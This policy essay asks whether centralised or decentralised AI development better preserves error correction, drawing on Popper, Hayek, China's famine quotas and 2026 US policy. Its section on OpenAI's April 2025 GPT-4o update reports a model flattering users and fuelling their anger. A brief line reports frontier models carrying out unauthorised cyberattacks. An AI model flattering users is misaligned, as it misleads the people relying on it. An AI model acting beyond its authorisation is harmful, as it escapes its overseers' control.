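# Does centralised or decentralised AI development better preserve the ability to correct errors?

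## What counts as correcting an error in AI development?

In centralised development, one project or authority builds the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), or decides what anyone may build and release. In decentralised development, several independent organisations build such AI and each decides for itself. The dispute over which is better is partly about wealth and power, but much of it concerns mistakes. An AI model learns its behaviour from patterns in data rather than following instructions written by a programmer, so its developers cannot fully predict what it will do. Governments that write rules for AI are hardly better placed, because the technology changes within months. Both developers and governments will make mistakes, so it matters whether those mistakes can be corrected.

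### From a mistake to a remedy

Correction takes four steps. Someone notices the error, the news reaches a person with authority, that person acts, and the action undoes the harm or at least stops it.

In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model that answers nearly all medical questions well, but it recommends a common painkiller to people taking a certain blood thinner, and the painkiller can make them bleed. A hospital pharmacist notices the error after she sees three such patients in a month, asks where they got the idea, and tries the question herself. Her report to the company's support address sits among thousands of complaints about slow replies until an employee sees what it is and takes it to the head of safety. The head of safety blocks all questions about medicines that day rather than wait some weeks for a retrained model, although this deprives other users of good answers.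 The company then has to warn the people who already took the advice and replace the model wherever it runs.

This process can fail at any step. Three patients might go to three different hospitals, so nobody connects their cases. The head of safety might know everything and still wait because a rival is about to release a competing product. The final step depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers. If the company keeps the weights on its own computers and users reach the model over the internet, one change protects everybody. If the company has published the weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called an open-weight model, and old copies keep giving the old advice. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of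 Open-Weight Models*). But publishing the weights also helps people notice errors, because outside researchers can examine an open-weight model far more closely than one they can only send questions to.

### Four kinds of error

Everyone who sees the painkiller advice agrees that it is an error. Such agreement is typical when a model is faulty, meaning that it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Some frontier models, the most capable models of the day, have done worse and carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The developer can retrain, restrict or withdraw a faulty model.

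A faulty rule is a law, test or target that produces bad results when people obey it. The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) retells a Soviet example in *The Open Society as an Enemy*. Planners judged factories partly by how much raw material they used, so factories made larger sofas, and chandeliers so heavy that they risked pulling out of the ceiling. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained about this publicly in 1957. He tried to fix the problem by attaching prices to goods, but the planners were to set the prices, so the same people went on guessing what buyers wanted. An AI counterpart would be a safety test that a model can pass by avoiding certain words. Every developer subject to the test would share the fault, and each could show that it had complied.

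A wrong pace or direction is harder to see, because there may be no single model or rule at fault. Developers may be building AI faster than anyone learns to control it, or so slowly that patients wait years for treatments they could have had. To notice either error, people must compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would allow the United States to slow down, and getting no clear answer. Without such a figure, it is hard to say what evidence would show that the current pace is a mistake.

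An error can also be a wrong aim or value. A company might train a model to keep people online for as long as possible, or a government might want one that finds and silences its critics, and the model might do the job perfectly and pass every test. The people in charge would not consider this an error, so others have to object, and they need some way to make those in charge listen or to replace them. Evidence of harm may not be enough to persuade those in charge. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) argued that planners who believe they know where history is heading come to accept suffering as a necessary part of getting there, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains.

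An arrangement can therefore be good at correcting one kind of error and poor at another. For example, a company that can repair a faulty model in an afternoon may be unable to change the pace of its industry.

### Four questions inside the word "centralised"

People who argue about centralisation often mean different things by it: how many projects build frontier models, who can permit or forbid a release, who holds the weights, or who checks the work. AI development can be centralised in some of these respects and decentralised in others.

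In the United States in late 2026, for example, several private companies compete hard to build frontier models, yet the federal government has made itself something close to a single gatekeeper. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both describe de facto licensing. The administration used export controls against one leading developer in June, then reportedly finalised a "voluntary" framework for frontier models in early August and declined to make it public. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* adds that the executive can block a model's release, or pull one from the market, without being bound by a specific statute or published rules.

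So the power to forbid is centralised, but development remains dispersed, and checking is even more so. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump under which auditors inside and outside the companies would assess safety. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press. No comprehensive federal law governs AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), while legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills by July.

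China also has several developers, including large technology firms such as Alibaba and start-ups such as DeepSeek, but most of them publish the weights of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Whatever power the Chinese state has over a release, neither it nor the developer can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

If five developers answer to one gatekeeper, five sets of engineers may each spot a danger, but only the gatekeeper can order a release stopped, and if it misjudges, the mistake affects all five. When ten companies hire the same auditor, development is decentralised but checking is centralised, so the auditor misses the same kinds of problems at all ten.

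### Why correctability is a standard of its own

Popper's political philosophy gives a reason to compare arrangements for AI development by how well they allow errors to be corrected, rather than by which produces the best or safest AI. Political thinkers had long treated "Who should rule?" as the fundamental question. Popper replaced it with the question, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He defended democracy on this ground, because elections can remove a government without bloodshed, and did not claim that the majority is always right.

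The same change of question suits AI. A brilliant and well-meaning team with sole control might make fewer mistakes than a group of rivals for ten years, then make one in the eleventh that it cannot correct. Comparing results over the first ten years would not reveal this risk. Preventing errors also matters, because an arrangement that makes many errors does harm even if it corrects them, and some errors leave nobody able to correct them.

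Popper recommended what he called piecemeal social engineering. The reformer picks a specific evil, such as unemployment, changes one institution, watches what happens and adjusts. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Popper describes this reformer as "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved". When little else has changed, people can trace an effect to its cause, which they cannot do after a general upheaval. A small mistake is also easy to reverse.

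Popper contrasted this with "utopian" engineering, the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. Rebuilding harms many people, so the planners need great power to override them, and they need it for generations. As Alexander reconstructs the argument, each new leader may want a different blueprint and knock down what the last one built. Popper also held that nobody has the knowledge such a plan requires. The economist Friedrich Hayek similarly argued that this knowledge is spread among many people and cannot all be gathered in one place. Authoritarian rulers also discourage criticism and so cut themselves off from news of their own failures, which makes noticing and reporting the first of the four steps to fail.

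For an AI developer, piecemeal practice might mean giving a new model to a few thousand users before a hundred million, changing one safeguard at a time and keeping the old version ready to restore. None of this requires many developers. A single national project could work in small, reversible steps, while ten competing companies could each take a modest step and together produce an effect that nobody chose or can undo. Popper did not always favour dispersing power. He preferred two-party systems to coalitions because they let voters tell which party to blame, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he overlooked how often rival parties share power in the United States. His argument for piecemeal change can be used to test both centralised and decentralised development, but it does not settle which is better.

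The test is also hard to apply. When Popper wrote his main political works, in the late 1930s and early 1940s, he regarded the Soviet experiments, or at least the early ones, as piecemeal. Their full horrors were not yet widely known, and he was inclined to think well of the revolution. One of them, the collectivisation of agriculture, led to some 10 million deaths. If Popper could misclassify that, a government or company can surely persuade itself that its own plans are modest and reversible.

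Alexander raises a different objection, that Popper offered a false choice between mending one institution and rebuilding everything. A third course is to treat a set of intertwined problems together, because solving any one of them alone makes the others better or worse. Alexander borrows from evolutionary biology the image of a landscape in which each point is a possible combination of policies and its height shows how well society does there. A reformer who only steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, which may be far lower than the highest mountain. To reach the mountain, society may have to go down through a valley. Alexander's examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the United States and Clement Attlee's reforms in Britain after the Second World War, which changed many things at once without trying to plan every detail.

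This seems right as far as it goes, and it applies to AI. If the whole industry is moving too fast, a company that slows down alone may change little except its own position. But a piecemeal reformer treats worse results as a sign of error, while a reformer who expects to cross a valley, where things get worse before they get better, loses that signal at least for a time and cannot easily tell whether the decline is temporary. Britain could still correct its errors because voters could judge the programme as a whole. They removed Attlee's government in 1951, and its successor sold the steel industry back to private owners but kept the National Health Service. Large coordinated change is therefore compatible with correction, provided that someone outside the plan keeps the power to end it and its parts can be reversed separately.

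### The industry in December 2026, and the argument over who should own it

A few American companies lead AI development. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. Open-weight models from any country trail by less. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the models available to the public on 3 December and found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, lagged by 177 days.

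Other estimates are larger. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the Chinese lag might be growing to as much as nine months, as the United States tightened access to advanced chips and American companies made their models harder to copy. The figures differ partly because they rest on different tests, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. All the estimates are in months, so an American gatekeeper that holds back a dangerous capability probably gains well under a year before something similar is available for download.

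Who should control the leading AI companies has become an ordinary political question. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, and he introduced a bill to that effect on 18 June 2026. The government would get voting shares and equal representation on each board, which it could use to block decisions that harm the public. The Reuters columnist Mike Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, reports that President Trump was also open to public stakes and called the idea "almost" a partnership with the American public. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take the companies over outright. Even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in March that it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence, though Futurism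 reports that he thought this unlikely on the current path.

Adam Thierer rejects all of it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes markets as a process of discovery, in which constant competition shows which ideas work, and argues that public ownership would replace that process with officials' choices. Sanders and Thierer in effect disagree about which step of correction is weak. Sanders thinks the public can see the danger but lacks the power to act on it, while Thierer worries that if officials chose, nobody would find out what works.

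Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a government that both regulates an AI developer and owns shares in it has a reason to go easy on it in an investigation, a liability claim or a break-up. Kalash would therefore allow public stakes only if an independent fund held them and its votes were capped or suspended. That would keep the regulator impartial, but it would take away most of the blocking power that Sanders wants from the shares.

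## What does a central overseer of AI not know?

Thierer's case against public ownership of AI companies comes from an older dispute among economists over whether a government could run a whole economy without markets. Those who said it could not argued that even an honest and brilliant planner would fail, because he would lack the knowledge he needed and would have trouble seeing his own mistakes.

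### From Mises to Hayek

The economist Ludwig von Mises set out the problem in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a state that owns everything used in production and gives its citizens coupons for consumer goods. The citizens still trade these goods with one another, so if a cigar regularly fetches five cigarettes, officials can see how smokers value the two. But nobody trades steel or lathes, because the state owns them all, so no rate of exchange forms. A planner deciding between a steel bridge and a concrete one can count the tonnes of material and hours of work each would take, but he has no common unit for comparing them. He also can't tell afterwards whether he chose the wasteful one, whereas a private builder who makes the same mistake loses money.

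Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, replied in 1936–37 that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error. As Jacek Kochanowicz describes the scheme in an introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises, the board announces a price for every input. Factory managers must keep costs as low as possible and produce until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board raises copper's price if copper runs short and lowers it if copper piles up. Abba Lerner, another socialist economist, argued for the same pricing rule.

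In Lange's scheme, a central board corrects errors by treating a shortage as a sign of a mistake and changing the price. In his first reply, in 1940, Friedrich Hayek argued that to check whether a manager had found the cheapest method, an inspector would have to work out what else the factory could have done. This would have to be done for every factory in the country, and the managers would have little reason to help.

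There is also the sheer amount of work. The Soviet government set 22 million prices, according to Yuri Maltsev's foreword to the same edition, and a Soviet economist joked that a complete and consistent plan for the following year would be ready, with the help of computers, in 30,000 years. The joke is about arithmetic, though, and Hayek came to think that arithmetic was the lesser difficulty. A faster computer does not help a planner who never receives the facts. (Whether advanced AI could gather them as well is a separate question.)

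Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that a well-chosen body of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but argued that they would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat will fall vacant next week. Such facts are worth money and soon go out of date. They are also lost in statistics, because a statistician has to add together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. Hayek concluded that such decisions have to rest with the "man on the spot".

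People could not pass on some of this knowledge even if they wanted to. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know how to do or judge but cannot fully put into words. The economics newsletter Knowledge Problem gives the usual example of riding a bicycle. A rider can explain pedals and steering, but the learner still has to fall off a few times. The newsletter adds that some knowledge does not exist until people deal with one another. For example, a customer may not know what she would pay for something until she has to choose.

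The man on the spot has the opposite weakness of knowing little about anywhere else. Hayek argued that prices make up for this. Suppose that a tin mine closes. Its customers now bid for tin elsewhere, which raises the price. A company that makes cans then uses less tin or switches to another metal. The price of that metal rises too, so its other users economise in turn. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know about the mine. The others need to know only the price, and they would have responded the same way if it had risen because of a new use for tin.

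Hayek believed that this kind of adjustment was also faster than central direction, but that is less certain. In the Second World War, governments of very different kinds came to believe that allocating resources through prices was too slow and too risky, and gave much of the work to officials.

### China's grain quotas, 1959–61

Hayek's argument is mostly reasoning from examples, so it needs testing against a historical case. Mao Zedong's China provides one, because by the late 1950s the central government controlled how food was grown, distributed and eaten. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959–61, most of them in the countryside. Meng, Qian and Yared's *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2015) traces part of the death toll to the way the state collected grain. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *The Institutional Causes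 of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010), called an earlier version of the paper "a very good applied study of Mises and Hayek".

Meng and her colleagues first counted the food in 19 provinces, which held 77 per cent of the population. The 1959 harvest was down about 15 per cent per head, but after the state had taken its share, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimated that people needed 804 to stay alive and 1,871 to do heavy labour and raise healthy children. There was enough food on average, so some rural areas must have had far less than others.

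They then found that provinces that grew more grain per head had higher death rates, but only during the famine. Local officials in those years often exaggerated their harvests, which could have produced this pattern artificially. To get round this, the economists estimated each harvest from rainfall, temperature, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these related to grain output in more normal years. They also counted survivors by year of birth in the 1990 census, across 511 counties. In counties where conditions favoured grain, unusually few people born during the famine were still alive.

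The quotas explain this. Officials needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so they based each area's quota on crops from two or more years earlier and collected that amount regardless of the current harvest. Meng and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary country of two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. The government expects a bad harvest one year in five. It calculates each region's average harvest, leaves the region an equal share of the national total, and takes the rest as a fixed quota.

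| | Harvest, normal year | Harvest, bad year | Fixed quota | Left to eat, normal year | Left to eat, bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A (fertile) | 250 | 200 | 106 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | 29 | 141 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | receives 134 | 134 | 134 |

In the bad year the country has 336 tons and needs 300, so nobody has to starve. But the fertile region loses the most grain while its quota stays the same, so it is left with less than it needs. To estimate how much this mattered in China, the economists compared deaths in each province with the gap between the harvest officials would have expected and the actual harvest. They attribute 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's excess deaths to the quota system. They describe the calculation as rough, and it cannot separate the harm done by taking too much grain from that done by sending relief too late.

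That figure reflects problems of incentives as well as ignorance, so it should not be read as the share of deaths due to ignorance. Some of the obstacles were failures of knowledge in Hayek's sense. China had bad roads and few rural telephones, a political purge had removed many of its statisticians, and a committee of about seven men made nearly all procurement decisions. But the peasants knew by autumn how bad the harvest was, and incentives were much of the reason that knowledge did not reach the government. Local leaders under-reported harvests to keep grain back and over-reported them to look successful. A quota that ignores reports removes the reason to lie, so the inflexible rule was partly a defence against dishonest officials.

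Some of the news did reach the leadership. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, raised the danger of famine with other leaders in July 1959, before the autumn collection. They either did not believe him or blamed lax enforcement of collective farming. In terms of the four steps of correction, someone had noticed the error and told people with authority, but they did not act. Better statistics might not have changed their minds.

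The state had also made it hard for anyone to act without permission. It banned private stores of grain, shut down markets and stopped peasants from moving away, so villagers who knew they were starving could do little about it. When officials relented in 1960, households planted sweet potatoes for themselves and traded food on the black market, which the government sometimes tolerated. This food kept people alive until the next harvest.

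China's experience after the famine complicates the lesson for Hayek's followers. China kept the quotas but took much less grain, with procurement falling from almost 30 per cent of output in 1960 to about 10 per cent in 1965, and it had no further famine. A central authority that cannot learn quickly can still leave a margin for error. Markets also do not guarantee that food reaches hungry people, because high prices show merchants only where people can pay. Meng and colleagues cite Amartya Sen's finding that people starved in Bengal in 1943 partly because rural labourers could not afford food from regions that had a surplus.

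### What is dispersed in AI, and what is only secret

An overseer of AI would lack several kinds of knowledge, only some of which resemble what Hayek's shipper knows. Knowledge of how a model fails in use is dispersed in the way Hayek described. Deployers, the companies that build a model into their own products, see failures that its developer never encounters. A bank might find that a model misreads one type of loan form, or a teacher might notice the same false date in eleven essays. Some of these people could write down what they saw, but others, such as a translator who finds a model's Polish stilted, may know that something is wrong without being able to say what.

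Other knowledge is held by only a few developers, who know what data they trained a model on, which answers they rewarded, how it did in internal tests and what their unreleased models can do. Much of this is already written down, and developers could send it to a regulator. They keep it private because they fear competitors, lawsuits or embarrassment. Hayek's argument gives no reason to think that a central authority could not obtain and use it.

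A central overseer also lacks facts that nobody has yet. In *APA Section 553 and Hayek's Two Problems*, the law professor Yoon-Ho Alex Lee separates two problems that Hayek raised about central decisions. The familiar one is that knowledge is scattered. The other is that some of the relevant information appears only after a rule takes effect and people adjust to it, so consultation beforehand could not have found it. Similarly, an AI developer cannot find out before releasing a model how hundreds of millions of people will use it.

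### OpenAI's flattering update

All three gaps showed up in one week of April 2025. On the 24th, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

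OpenAI refined its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main measure, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought the thumbs ratings probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right.

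The company's automated tests gave good results, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. The test could hardly have caught the fault, because it recorded whether users were pleased, and the new answers pleased people too easily. Testing more users of the same kind would probably have produced the same result with more confidence.

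One check did raise a concern. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. They worried more about tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. This looks like tacit knowledge of the kind that Polanyi described, and it had already reached the people who made the decision. They weighed this vague unease against good test results and launched the model. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the worst error was that OpenAI had let the tests "overrule those vibe checks".

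In the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on OpenAI's own forum, one user complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and said that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

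The case of GPT‑4o's sycophancy supports both sides of the argument over centralisation. Within days, ordinary users reported what OpenAI's tests had missed, but the repair was quick because OpenAI had kept the model's weights to itself. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, and conceded that a single default could not suit them all.

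The case also shows that a private company can face the knowledge problem. OpenAI has competitors, but in relation to its users it was in much the same position as a planner, choosing one product for half a billion people on the basis of summary statistics. This fits Hayek's view of monopoly as halfway between central planning and competition.

Users may not report errors that are subtle. They noticed this one because the praise was ridiculous. Someone who receives slightly too much agreement over several months may think the model is good and press the thumbs-up. An error like that could spread among millions of people without any of them noticing anything to report.

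### The claim that regulators cannot know enough

Some critics of regulation conclude from Hayek that no government can regulate AI effectively. The lawyer Jeffrey Depp makes this argument in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, and says that Americans are therefore wrong to argue about whether Washington or the states should regulate AI. In Depp's view, regulators do not know enough to determine what AI should become, and if they did, politics would steadily turn limited oversight into extensive control. A summary of the essay by the Committee for Justice, where Depp works, adds that people often discover the dangers of AI only by using it, so a fixed rule written beforehand risks "locking in errors" and preventing the experiments that would have revealed them.

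Thierer wants to keep particular choices from officials, such as which firms deserve support and which technical solutions get developed. Those choices are close to the task at which the Soviet planners failed. But in the same piece for the R Street Institute, he accepts broad taxes and "generally applicable regulations" as more sensible ways to deal with worries about AI. In *CFJ Op-Ed*, even Depp opposes a regulatory vacuum and asks policymakers for humility and for rules that leave room to experiment.

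This retreat matters because how much a regulator needs to know depends on what it is trying to do. Officials would need the knowledge of thousands of doctors, patients and engineers to choose the best design for a medical chatbot, but they need to know very little to require that its developer report deaths. The argument is therefore strong against officials choosing designs and weak against reporting rules. A rule that names a particular test lies somewhere between the two, and Depp's warning applies well to it. If a law had required the tests that OpenAI ran in April 2025, the flattering model would have passed them.

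If nobody can foresee a model's dangers, a developer who releases it is also deciding without knowing them. Depp trusts markets and competition to find errors afterwards, though how well competition between developers does this is a separate question. Relying on finding errors after release is reasonable for a chatbot that flatters people, but much less reassuring for a model whose first serious failure nobody could reverse.

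### What prices leave out and what a centre can collect

No price signals catastrophic risk in the way that the price of tin signals a shortage. When tin is short, the people who buy it soon pay more, so they change what they do. If a developer runs a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster, most of the possible victims are not its customers, and nobody pays more until the disaster happens. Investors might mark down the company's shares, but shareholders can lose no more than they put in, while the damage could be far greater. Insurers would have no history of such disasters from which to set a premium. In the GPT-4o case, user ratings and preferences, the nearest things to a market signal, favoured the faulty version.

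Prices are also a poor way to reward people for looking for errors. An investor who discovers a shortage of tin can profit by buying early, although he gains less the more quickly the price reveals what he has found. The pharmacist who spots dangerous advice about painkillers gains nothing from writing to the company, because there is no market for her knowledge, even though it is very valuable to other people's patients.

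Somebody has to collect information about this kind of danger deliberately, and where developers hold it privately, a law can make them hand it over. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to record serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this is valuable for "unknown unknowns", cases in which a model might be dangerous and the regulator would not know to ask about it. However, the duty depends heavily on how a serious incident is defined, and four days of flattery by a model might well fall outside the definition.

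Disclosure laws also cannot give a regulator information about problems that the company itself has not noticed. If inspectors had read every file at OpenAI on 23 April 2025, they would have found good test results and a few remarks about tone. The economist Roland Fryer seems to have the right ambition for regulators. In a March 2026 Wall Street Journal passage, reproduced in aritang's *WSJ Opinion*, he says that regulators always lack at least some information, and that the question is whether they build systems that reveal it or hide it further.

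American agencies already have one such system. Before adopting a rule, they must generally publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and take them into account. Lee considers this a good answer to the problem of scattered knowledge, although well-organised industries can overwhelm the process. Comments can't supply facts that emerge only later, so Lee recommends treating a rule as a reasonable first step and building in ways to revise it, for example by making it take effect only under stated conditions. This is close to Popper's piecemeal reform.

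The remaining reply is stronger: a centre can sometimes know more than the people on the spot. The best-known example is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office under the US president that reviews the major rules federal agencies propose. Agencies know their own subjects deeply but may overlook everything else. One may spend huge sums removing the last tenth of a minor risk while a worse risk outside its area goes unregulated, or may unknowingly write a rule that creates trouble for another agency. OIRA sees all the proposals and can consider them together.

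Some legal scholars argue that agencies in the United States mostly cannot do this themselves by talking to one another, although in principle they could. Agency heads are political appointees who leave after a few years, so they seldom build the trust that informal cooperation depends on. The agencies differ greatly in size and procedure, and there are many of them. More than a dozen took part in the response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and the result was slow and confused. Agencies also have no equivalent of the prices through which Hayek's traders adjust to one another.

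This argument seems to apply to AI, since rare errors spread across many institutions are among the hardest for dispersed observers to notice. A model used in hospitals, banks and power stations falls under several agencies, and each may see a few odd failures that look like accidents. Similarly, if the patients who took the painkiller advice go to different hospitals, only somebody who receives every hospital's reports can connect the cases.

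OIRA's critics use Hayek's argument that knowledge is dispersed. Agency staff complain that its analysts overrule scientists on technical questions the analysts do not understand, and that much of what an agency knows comes from enforcing rules and cannot be conveyed in a memo to the White House. OIRA mostly blocks new regulation, and several of its defenders admire Hayek. They cite dispersed knowledge as a reason to keep agencies out of markets, but overlook it when a central office overrules the agencies. The critics' point would apply to an AI office too. It could learn from its files that forty hospitals had reported the same bleeding, but it would still have to call a pharmacist to find out why.

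## Could advanced AI give the centre the knowledge it lacks?

An office that can call one pharmacist about a pattern of bleeding cannot call forty pharmacists about every unusual pattern in its files. An advanced AI could make all those calls at once, read the patients' records and compare the answers the same afternoon. Hayek was thinking of human overseers. If a machine could collect and make sense of what people on the spot know, part of his case for leaving decisions to them would disappear.

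Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) built an economic model of this possibility in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They assume AI can do all the thinking work people do, and ask who should then own a business's assets. Ownership matters because the owner decides whatever the contracts leave open.

### A chain of cafés

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a franchise company and the managers of two of its cafés. Either headquarters owns the premises and ovens of both cafés, or each manager owns those of their own café. Before the cafés open, everyone chooses how much effort to put in. A manager might spend months learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, for example. No contract can specify this effort, because nobody can foresee everything that will matter, so people work harder the more of the proceeds they expect to keep. That share depends partly on what they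 could earn if the others walked away.

Two numbers describe the business. The coordination gain, λ (lambda), is the factor by which extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs the cafés together. If λ is 1, joint direction adds nothing. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the productivity of a manager's extra effort without headquarters, as a fraction of its productivity with headquarters. If α is 0.3, an extra hour of her work produces 30 per cent as much when she works alone.

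The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each party receives what it would add by joining the business, averaged over every order in which they could join. The two managers cannot team up without headquarters.

- In a third of the possible orders, a manager arrives last and adds the same amount whoever owns the ovens.
- In a sixth, she joins headquarters before the other manager does. Her effort then counts λ times as much if headquarters owns both cafés.
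- In the remaining half, she arrives before headquarters and has only what she can do alone. That is α if she owns her ovens and nothing if she doesn't.

Leaving out the part that is the same either way, her effort earns λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Multiplying both by six shows that she works harder under central ownership if

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. With α at 0.3, the condition holds if joint direction makes effort at least 1.9 times as productive. Central ownership can also produce more below that threshold if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

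So far the model has assumed that headquarters can use the ovens without knowing the neighbourhood. To represent Hayek's objection, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add local knowledge as a separate asset. They suppose that the ovens are worthless without it and that the manager cannot hand it over. If headquarters owns the ovens, it gains nothing because it does not know how to use them, and the manager loses her fallback. Local ownership therefore produces more, however large λ is.

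Headquarters may also have too little attention to go round. Suppose there are N similar managers and headquarters can process information about only K of their cafés. The condition for central ownership to win becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α at 0.3, the threshold is about 6.8 if headquarters can handle two cafés, 2.7 if it can handle five and 1.4 if it can handle all ten. If headquarters can handle only two, it coordinates those two, and the other eight managers have neither the gain from coordination nor ovens of their own.

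Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI removes both obstacles. It lets companies store and copy local knowledge by digitising records, learning experts' habits from transcripts and eye-tracking recordings, and finding patterns that no person could list, such as signs of fraud. It also raises K. By one estimate, people reason consciously at as little as 60 bits per second, whereas the models of 2025 could already take in hundreds of pages at once and look up more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

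Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge can also move outwards, because managers can use headquarters' expertise themselves if it becomes easy to copy. They think that close interdependence would still favour the centre. The model may understate the effect of this outward movement, because AI that raises K could also raise α. A café manager with an excellent AI accountant and buyer needs headquarters less. If α rose from 0.3 to 0.8 while K rose to ten, the threshold would be about 2.0 instead of 1.4.

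### Cookies, Walmart and turbulent times

The early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters told each branch when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said the manager's responsibility was to "execute the plan – not to plan". In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores to its head office by satellite. Central managers could see each product's sales as they happened, and they, not the store managers, decided what each branch would stock.

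The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have more than 40 per cent now. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research in which firms that invested more in information technology grew larger, more in sales than in staff. They say the evidence is consistent with their theory, but that past trends may not continue. Retail concentration also has other causes, such as investors buying up small firms to merge them.

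A central decision-maker's mistakes are also unusually easy to detect in retail. If Walmart sends too many umbrellas to Phoenix, they go unsold, and head office sees this in the same sales figures it used to place the order. An AI developer gets no such signal when its model subtly flatters users.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that local decisions may do better than central ones in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, when people need to react quickly to what they see around them. They expect such periods to interrupt the move towards centralisation but not reverse it. But AI development is turbulent, innovative and uncertain, so their exception applies to it.

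Rare cases are another exception. Software trained on past data handles common patterns well but can fail on unusual ones, and they point out that in medicine, safety-critical errors matter most in the unusual cases. They expect people's advantage here to shrink as AI learns to generalise from fewer examples. That seems likely, though an overseer would want evidence of it before replacing radiologists.

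### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In the café model, local knowledge already exists and only needs to be moved. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, which replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among others, argues that some knowledge in markets appears only once people act, as Lee argued about rules. In 1979 Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman, although the company's surveys kept finding no demand for a tape player that could not record. More survey data would not have helped, since people came to want the device partly because it existed.

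This is a good argument for experiments but a weaker one for dispersed control. Morita was at the top of a large company and overruled nearly everyone below him. His experiment worked because he was free to run it and customers could refuse the product. A central authority could also run trials, provided that it let people refuse the result and took notice when they did.

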